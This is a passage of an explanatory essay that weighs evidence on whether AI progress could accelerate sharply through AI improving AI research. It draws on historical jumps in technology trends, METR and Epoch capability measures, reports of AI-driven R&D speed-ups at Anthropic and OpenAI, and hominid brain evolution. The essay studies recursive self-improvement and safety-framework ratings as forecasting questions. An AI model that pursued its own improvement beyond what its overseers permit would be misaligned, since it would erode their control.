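| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes: up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information technology makes up a rising share of capital | Yes, though not for computers themselves in the latest years |
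| Productivity is accelerating in other industries, as it would if statistics missed gains in computing | No |

Nordhaus then extended the two positive trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches 80%. At its recent pace, the share would reach that level around 2100. The trend in information capital gives a date more than a century away.

The tests are good evidence that the information technology of the time was not setting off an economic explosion. They are weaker evidence about one that might start later. In the simulation, an economy can be heading for an explosion for decades before its growth rate becomes remarkable, so we should expect weak productivity growth early on whether or not an explosion is coming. The extrapolations also assume that capital's share keeps rising in a straight line, but it would rise faster if AI could suddenly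 do many more jobs. And the data end before any AI system could do much of a programmer's work.

### Fast AI in a slow economy

Nordhaus tested for fast economic growth, not a fast rise in AI capability. The economy could lag well behind AI research because other firms need time to adopt the technology.

Even a sector that doubles every year takes time to noticeably affect total economic growth. Suppose an automated sector starts at 0.1% of the economy. It adds 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year, then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. After four years, it has grown sixteenfold without adding a full point to annual growth. If it keeps doubling, it adds more than six points in the seventh year.

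The economy can also grow fast without any rise in AI capability. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model with no technological progress, the AI workers never improve, and output grows by 30% a year because their number keeps increasing.

The record of 2% growth is therefore mainly evidence about economies whose workers are people, and it provides little evidence about how fast AI itself can improve. Most of an intelligence explosion could happen before GDP growth accelerates.

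## How often technologies have jumped ahead of their trends

A national growth rate averages over thousands of products, so a single technology can leap forward without changing it much. To find out how often that happens, the research group AI Impacts collected historical data on trends such as the height of buildings, the speed of Atlantic crossings and the power of explosives. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate.

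*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) covers 37 trends (38 in some of the project's tallies). Ten events each put a measure more than 100 years ahead of its earlier trend, and another five each put one between ten and 100 years ahead. AI Impacts calls these 15 jumps robust because a researcher judged each new value to be clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Another 48 events also appeared to be jumps of ten years or more, but the data were too sparse or noisy to tell where the trend had been heading.

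| Event | Year | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
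| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

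The Eiffel Tower is missing from the list, although it was roughly 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built. That trend was so flat that almost any new record would equal centuries of progress. In more than four thousand years, nobody had built anything over 20% taller than the tallest pyramid. Compared with the tallest structures still standing in 1889, the tower was 54 years ahead.

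### Converting a jump into years

The superconductor record is a convenient example of how the conversion works. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first one, mercury, worked below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911, and by 1986 the record had reached 35 K. In 1987, YBCO reached 93 K. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the steps:

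- The past rate of progress is (35 − 4.2) / 75 ≈ 0.41 K a year.
- The new record adds 93 − 35 = 58 K.
- At the past rate, that would have taken 58 / 0.41 ≈ 141 years.
- One year actually passed, so the jump is 140 years.

This assumes the record rises by a constant number of degrees. If it rose by a constant percentage instead, the same data would give a jump of about 34 years, because going from 4.2 K to 35 K is already an eightfold increase. AI Impacts treats trends as linear or exponential unless they are very clearly something else, and its researchers chose between the two by eye.

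A new family of materials caused the jump. Physicists had mostly worked with metal alloys, and thought the accepted theory ruled out superconductors much above 30 K. In 1986, two researchers tried ceramics that contained copper and oxygen. Their first success raised the record from about 23 K to 35 K. Grace estimates that this increase equaled 26 years of progress at the previous rate, but does not consider it a robust jump. YBCO followed within a year.

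### Jumps and changes of slope

A jump raises a trend to a higher level at once, whereas a change of slope only makes later progress faster. Superconductors had both. YBCO raised the record temperature by 58 K in one year, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* finds that progress sped up from 0.41 K to 5.7 K a year. The faster pace did not last at normal atmospheric pressure. The record there reached 133 K in 1993 and stayed at that level for 33 years, until physicists at the University of Houston reached 151 K, as James (2026) reports in *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record*. After YBCO, the record took 39 years to rise another 58 K.

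The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size that had no lasting effect on the rate of growth. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, lost money for years, and kept most of its size records for about four decades. Land speed records, by contrast, went from rising by 1.8 mph a year to rising by 164 mph a year around the time jet-propelled cars arrived, but no single record was ten years ahead of the overall linear trend.

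Of the 38 trends, Grace counted 15 with at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump of ten years or more. Only 20 trends had such a jump, and at most one of the other 18 had a sharp change in rate. Grace infers that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the link must come from the method. If the data points are far apart, the first point on a steeper line is already well above the old line, and the calculation counts it as a jump.

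### How smooth progress produced a jump over the Atlantic

Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner.

Planes gradually got faster for 16 years before they affected the Atlantic speed record, because they couldn't fly far enough. A non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles of range, and early planes could fly only a few hundred feet. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 mph, which the best liners averaged by 1909, so if it had been able to cross, it would have been at most six years ahead of ships. When planes could finally make the crossing in 1919, the record rose all at once to reflect those 16 years of improvement.

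Something similar happened with missiles in 1957. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The record for delivering a weapon was under 300 knots. The first missile with enough range was therefore bound to exceed that record by a factor of more than 20, and Grace thinks anyone watching rocket speeds could have predicted the jump.

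### Why ten events do not make a base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one robust jump of more than a century. It would be a mistake to conclude that a new technology has a 32% chance of one. AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty and partly by searching online for graphs with abrupt rises, and then favoured those that looked promising and had usable data. It calls the result a loose upper bound for similar trends. (It also covered only part of the history of some trends, so it may have missed a few jumps.)

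The ten events are also not independent, because four of them involve faster ways of crossing the same ocean. The jumps would probably have been smaller for a narrower stretch of water, since planes would have crossed it earlier and at lower speeds.

The choice of measure matters just as much. Sixteen of the trends track a feature of a product that is not its main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. The six trends that track how well a product does its main job had no jumps of over a century. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that when people care about a measure, they search hard for improvements and find plenty of small ones. This is plausible, but people may also be quicker to suggest giant ships as examples than gradual improvements in cotton processing.

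Estimates of the jump vary widely even for a single ship. The *Great Eastern* is about 400 years ahead of the trend in weight or cargo capacity if that trend is exponential. But the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used for comparison, had been growing along a curve closer to a hyperbola, and the ship is only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent investigation, puts the jump at about 40 years because it uses length and counts the years until someone built a longer ship.

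The hyperbola implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Instead, growth in the largest ships seems to have stalled for decades. Like the trend behind the forecast of infinite population by 2026, this one accelerated but ran into some limit before the predicted date.

In the investigation, an average of only 1.4% of new data points in a trend were robust jumps of over a century of progress, but such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. Most progress came without them, even in a collection chosen to contain jumps. Still, the record does not support the claim that technologies always improve smoothly, and Grace writes that large jumps were more common than she had expected.

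### Whether nuclear weapons were sudden

For over a thousand years, explosives improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power, which is two doublings. The "Fat Man" bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which added 11 more. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* equates this jump to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 years if the earlier trend is drawn in other ways.

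Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the jump to two facts of physics. Nuclear reactions release something like a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with nothing in between. A nuclear explosion also needs a critical mass of material to sustain its chain reaction, so engineers could not start with a feeble bomb and work up. Without this threshold, the first bombs could have used the energy very inefficiently and then improved, much as the first jet cars to beat conventional ones were only slightly faster.

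A reader of Grace's essay objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, citing the Davy Crockett, a later American weapon with a total force of about ten tons of TNT. Per kilogram, however, the Davy Crockett is much closer to other nuclear weapons than to TNT. A weak bomb would also have saved little money in 1945 unless it needed much less uranium or plutonium, because about 90% of the budget went on factories and on producing these materials.

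The bomb looks much less abrupt by other measures. Physicists had considered it plausible since about 1939, and the Manhattan Project, which built it, took several years and cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The bomb was also not clearly cheaper than conventional explosives. In 2014 dollars, each additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, while TNT itself cost about $10,500 a ton. The whole project cost about $111,000 per ton when spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. The evidence on cost is weak, and the TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of a conventional bomb.

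Nuclear weapons were a sudden jump in explosive power per kilogram, but the work that led to them was gradual, and they may not have improved explosive power per dollar at all. The vast spending explains why the bomb arrived in 1945 rather than years later, but not why it was so much more powerful than TNT. For most purposes, power per kilogram is the measure that matters, since weight largely determines whether a single aircraft can destroy a city, and a war planner who tracked only the cost of explosives would have missed the change.

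### Slightly worse versions and critical thresholds

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a general reason to expect AI progress to be continuous. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly worse version of a world-transforming AI system first. That version would still be extremely capable, and would bring nearly as much economic growth and military power. The world would therefore change a great deal before the most powerful system arrived.

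Christiano turns this into a forecast, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The economy would grow by an average of about 19% a year for four years before it first grew by 100% in one year. He still gives a fast takeoff about a one-third chance.

The argument holds only if a slightly worse version of the technology is possible and someone wants to build it. The transatlantic telegraph and the atomic bomb are difficult cases for the first condition. A cable that reaches nine-tenths of the way across the Atlantic carries no messages to the other side, and nine-tenths of a critical mass does not explode. The second condition seems more likely to hold for AI, because companies already pay for systems that do only part of a job.

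Yudkowsky's reply is that smooth inputs can have abrupt effects when they cross a threshold. His usual example is also nuclear, but it is not the leap in bombs. As Grace points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015), the analogy concerns a reactor that goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as physicists add material. If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, and *k* is below 1, then a single neutron starts a chain with an average total of

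1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

neutrons. At *k* = 0.9 the total is 10, at 0.99 it is 100, and at 0.999 it is 1,000. Once *k* passes 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. Physicists could add the same amount of uranium each time and get very different results from the last addition.

AI could have thresholds of this kind. If a research project had 100 steps and failed when any one of them went wrong, an AI system that got each step right 95% of the time would finish fewer than 1% of projects. At 99% reliability it would finish 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. These numbers are invented, and real researchers can usually go back and fix a mistake. But someone who tracked only finished projects might see almost nothing and then a sudden surge, even though reliability had been improving all along.

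The history of flight gives some support to both sides. Yudkowsky's argument explains the jump in the Atlantic record very well. But planes had become important long before they could cross an ocean, and Alcock and Brown flew a modified First World War bomber, so Christiano can reasonably say that slightly worse planes had already changed warfare. A threshold makes a jump likely in the measure that depends on it, but other measures often give warning. Even in the reactor, 1 − *k* shrinks steadily towards zero, so physicists who measure it can tell how close the reactor is to the threshold.

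A threshold in the feedback loop itself would also look different from the one in a reactor. If improvements in AI raise Cunningham and colleagues' sum, *a* + *b* × *c*, from 0.98 to 1.02, progress goes from slowly losing speed to slowly gaining it, but capability does not jump. A reactor can surge because its cycles take a fraction of a second. If each cycle of AI research takes months, crossing the threshold changes the slope gradually, and only much shorter cycles would make the change look sudden.

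### Smooth progress can be very fast

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree more about whether AI will advance in jumps than about how fast it will advance. Even in Christiano's gradual scenario, the world economy doubles in four years, compared with about 20 now. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares such scenarios to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous. In Tom Davidson's model, which it discusses, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

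A hypothetical example shows how AI Impacts' method can miss a rapid acceleration. Suppose a technology advances by one unit a year for ten years, then by two, four and eight units in the next three. Those three years bring 14 units, or 14 years of progress at the old pace. If there is one data point a year and the past rate is the average since the start, the jumps ahead of trend are 1, 2.7 and 5 years. None reaches AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a discontinuity, and more frequent data would make each jump smaller.

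A self-sustaining acceleration could therefore run for years without a single jump large enough for AI Impacts to count, so the rarity of large jumps is evidence mainly against a sudden leap. Changes of slope are more relevant to an acceleration, and they were fairly common and sometimes enormous. The pace of land speed records, for example, rose about ninetyfold. But the faster pace usually came from a new kind of engine, material or machine rather than from a feedback loop, so these cases are precedents for a one-off speed-up. Such a speed-up can also fade, as it did in superconductors at normal pressure, where progress stalled for a long time.

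## AI's own trend lines

AI progress now has its own measurements, which can be compared with those for ships and superconductors. The two broadest are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both rose fairly steadily for years, then began rising faster around 2024. In November 2026, METR reported what looks like a second speed-up, this time inside a single company, and attributed most of it to the company's use of AI.

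### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt them. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable timings. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each AI model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

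P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person and k describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person does in two hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed also knew little about the projects beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire rather than by an experienced employee, who would be faster.

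| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

All but the last row date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its method, lowering the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

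### A steeper line since 2024

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, or grew 3.6-fold a year. In its January update, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At 89 days, horizons grow 17-fold a year.

Some of this change came from METR expanding its task set from 170 to 228. The expansion lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

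The time-horizon scale may also exaggerate the speed-up. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The best models of early 2024 were still in the easier range, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it by February 2025. Between that model and Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, doubling about every 113 days. That is slower than doubling every 89 days but much faster than every 196 days.

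The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. The slope would be wrong only if the error varied with task length, for instance because METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people.

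METR also found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, so there was no sign of the finite-time blow-up pattern. But nearly all the AI models in that data came out before AI could do much useful research.

Since early 2026, the best models have been getting too capable for the test to measure reliably. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for just five of those. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she concluded that her forecast was much too low, although she doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the series can't show whether the doubling time has shortened again.

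METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), tries to fix this with harder tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found continued exponential growth on those with answers a computer can check. The models did worse on new tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

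### Why one test leaps and the index climbs

To combine benchmarks of different difficulty into the ECI, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on each one follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the scores. The index is C, converted to a convenient scale. A benchmark that every new model passes no longer helps to rank them, but harder benchmarks still do, so the index can keep rising.

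GPT-4 scores 125.8 on this index, GPT-5 scores 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scores 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024, at 15 points a year, which implies roughly 8 points a year before then. Its later data show 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra works out to about 16 points a year. Growth in the best score therefore sped up once and then stayed at nearly the same pace.

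Progress can look much faster on a single benchmark than on the ECI. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in early September on the foundation's standard test setup. Astra also scored 99.9% that day on a setup that used OpenAI's own memory-management features, but the gap between its two scores comes from the setup, not from further progress. At its usual pace, the ECI would have gained only six or seven points between March and September.

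Much of the leap in the ARC-AGI-3 score comes from the shape of the curve. If we treat the score as a chance of success, the odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They roughly tripled every month, which is very fast, but the pace did not rise, even though the score gained about 30 points in the first four months and another 32 in the next six weeks. The same growth in the odds adds far fewer points near the bottom of an S-curve than in the middle. Different benchmarks reach the middle at different times, so a composite of them is smoother than any one.

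AI companies also try to raise their scores on popular benchmarks. Interconnects' 2025 essay *State of play of AI progress* describes how companies pay for new training data that closely resembles a benchmark without copying its questions. Scores on that benchmark then rise sharply without an equal gain elsewhere.

A smooth composite index can also hide an acceleration in some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop depends only on the narrow abilities. If progress in these accelerated while progress elsewhere continued at the same rate, an index of mixed benchmarks would understate the acceleration within the loop.

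### The inputs behind the straight lines

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means that a quantity grows by the same factor each year, and the inputs to AI have grown this way. In estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, the staff of leading AI companies doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, and AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year.

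Growth in these inputs can account for the slope of the ECI. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, each 1% increase in training computing adds 0.065 points. At that rate, growth of 4.5-fold a year adds about 10 points, and a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency adds another 7. The total of 17 is close to the observed 14 to 16. This isn't an independent check, because researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency as whatever progress computing does not explain. But it does suggest that the line is steady because the inputs grow steadily, so the line isn't evidence of a natural speed limit on AI.

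The line could bend downwards for the same reason. An input that cost 1% of world output and tripled in cost every year would exceed all of world output within about four years. Local opposition is already a constraint in the United States, where developers have cancelled $85 billion of data centre projects in three years. If the amount of computing used for training stopped growing, the index would rise by about 7 points a year on this calibration. The rise would probably be smaller, since Gundlach and colleagues found that many past efficiency gains depended on scale.

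A plausible explanation for the change of pace in 2024 is that AI companies began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for correct answers. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, predicts that the pace will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. An activity that starts at 5% of a budget can increase its share at most twentyfold. AI speeding up AI research is a much less likely cause of the 2024 change, because AI was not clearly making engineers faster even a year later.

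Total AI revenue can accelerate even when each company grows at a constant rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue (without Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies grow at constant rates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, and the faster one starts with a tenth of their combined revenue, the total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

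### Evidence of feedback inside the companies

The AI companies' own figures on automation have risen steeply. Anthropic said in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. It added that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it rated "High" for AI self-improvement in its safety framework.

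All of these figures are self-reported, and they describe how much work AI does, not how much faster the models improve. Anthropic had earlier found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to affect the trend. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to staff interviews, training data and the scores of unreleased models. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

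Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 times its old level, just short of the doubling Anthropic had looked for. METR's overall range runs from 1.3 to 3 times, which extends well below and well above a doubling.

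If overall progress became 1.9 times as fast, software progress would have to have sped up by more than that, because hardware did not accelerate. If 10 of every 17 points came from computing, as in the calibration above, doubling the total would mean that algorithms improved about three times as fast as before. In informal polls, employees said that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive, though METR considered this very weak evidence. Both figures could be right if some steps of the work remain slow, since people who do only half of a job 12 times as fast finish the whole job just 1.8 times as fast.

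METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real gain, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review.

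The result also seems to conflict with the steady 14 to 16 points a year on the public ECI. This is partly because the public index tracks the best released model from any company, while METR tracked one company and included unreleased models. Adding those models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A company that improves faster than its rivals may also need time to catch up before it raises the overall record. Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models can argue that the rate has not changed, apart from a single step up.

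The start of the speed-up is harder to date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Real research tasks

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks have badly misled forecasters. He points to OpenAI's records of how its agents perform on its researchers' actual work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that those agents completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, would predict.

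The underlying numbers are more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely rose, from 13 minutes to 16.

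Both results follow from the same four percentages. The odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and moved the 50% point much further than the 80% point. The 80% figures are especially rough because they lie far outside the range of task lengths in the data. Naam is right that agents are still unreliable, but the 80% horizon alone doesn't show that they have stopped improving. Researchers may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hold the success rate down.

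His other point is stronger. A 50% horizon of about two hours on real work in October is far below the 12 hours that METR estimated for a model released in February. METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code to run and serve models. If the remaining difficult tasks limit the pace of research, as the bottleneck argument suggests, a benchmark horizon will overstate how close AI is to doing research alone.

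### What a departure would look like

AI Impacts counts a jump as a discontinuity only if it equals at least ten years of progress. On the ECI, that would take a gain of about 140 points from one model to the next, compared with a total gain of 41 points from GPT-4 to Astra.

A one-off speed-up would show as a new, steeper straight line. At 14 points a year, the best public model would score about 181 in September 2027, and at twice that pace about 195. That gap should be visible within a year, unless companies hold back their best models for longer than they used to. If they do, the public index could stay on its old line, or even flatten, while progress inside the companies accelerated.

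Self-sustaining acceleration would keep steepening the trend line, for example from 14 points a year to 20 and then to 30, without faster growth in computing or staff. The doubling time of METR's time horizon would keep getting shorter. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans more than three and a half doublings, about a year of progress at recent rates, so such a change could go undetected in METR's series for some time.

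Makrehchi proposes a simpler test, in which AI remains an ordinary technology as long as simple scaling models keep predicting its performance. This test would catch a sudden break, but it could miss a feedback loop that strengthened while hardware growth slowed, because the two changes could cancel out and leave the trend line straight. The sources of growth are therefore as informative as its speed. If companies bought new hardware more slowly for a year or two and their models kept improving at the old rate, that would be better evidence of feedback than another year of rapid progress in which every input grew.

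## Hominid brains as a precedent for rising returns to intelligence

Trend lines show how fast AI improves, but not how much a further gain in intelligence would be worth. For evidence on that, Yudkowsky turns to hominids, the branch of apes that led to humans, as the one case in which minds went from chipping stones to landing on the Moon. Hominids became more intelligent under ordinary natural selection, and he sees no sign that the gains were shrinking. He infers that a mind able to direct its own improvement would improve faster and faster.

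### Three million years of growth

The human and chimpanzee lineages split six or seven million years ago. For about the first half of the time since then, hominid brains stayed close to the size of an ape's, and then they roughly tripled. The volumes below are rounded averages, some from only a few skulls.

| Species | When it lived | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | today | 390 cm³ |
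| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to about 110,000 years ago | 900 cm³ |
| Neanderthals | about 400,000–40,000 years ago | 1,450 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | from about 300,000 years ago | 1,350 cm³ |

A tripling in three million years is one doubling every 1.9 million years, compared with Hanson's 34 million for earlier animal brains.

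The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its resting energy, roughly twice the share in other primates. It is about three and a half times as large as a chimpanzee's (Yudkowsky's paper rounds this up to four). Where human and chimpanzee DNA line up, only about 1.2% of the letters differ. Yet humans build nuclear reactors while chimpanzees crack nuts with stones, so the difference in achievement seems far out of proportion to the difference in brains or genes.

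### From growing brains to growing returns

Yudkowsky begins by noting that an animal can use a calorie in its brain, muscles or immune system. If an extra calorie did more good in the immune system than in the brain, animals with slightly smaller brains would leave more offspring. Over time, the last calorie used in each part of the body should therefore provide about the same benefit.

Suppose a mutation then lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If further thinking is of little use, the brain should shrink. If further thinking is valuable, the brain may grow instead. Economists call this effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting gets cheaper, for example, people sometimes light so many more rooms that they spend more in total. Hominid brains grew, and Yudkowsky concludes that more neurons improved thinking and that better thinking led to more offspring.

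By his figures, *Australopithecus* took about 3.2 million years to become *Homo erectus*, which took another 1.8 million to become modern humans. If each improvement had been ten times harder than the last, he would expect the second stage to have taken far longer than the first. He admits that the choice of these three species as markers is arbitrary, and that his case rests partly on how skulls, tools and campfires look when arranged by date.

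Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger, which would hide falling returns. Yudkowsky thinks it almost certainly did, since the more hominids did with their brains, the more their rivalry depended on brains. He replies with a result from population genetics. A new mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and if it succeeds it needs about

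2 ln(N) / s

generations, where N is the size of the population. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations, or some 22,000 years for humans. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance is 0.6% and the spread takes ten times as long. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen very far, brain evolution would almost have stopped.

This sets a minimum for the gain in offspring from each mutation, but not for the gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges that a tiny mental advantage can bring many children if everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest.

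If the Jones equation is applied to brains, with selection in place of research effort and intelligence in place of technology, the result depends heavily on how selection changed. If brain volume is a fair measure of intelligence and selection stayed constant, growth at a steady percentage implies that β is close to zero, and a mind that did its own research would accelerate sharply. If selection for intelligence instead became ten times stronger while brains tripled, β is about 2.1 and, with no duplicated effort, *r* is about 0.5, so the same mind would slow down. Nobody has measured how much selection changed, and brain volume is a poor measure of intelligence.

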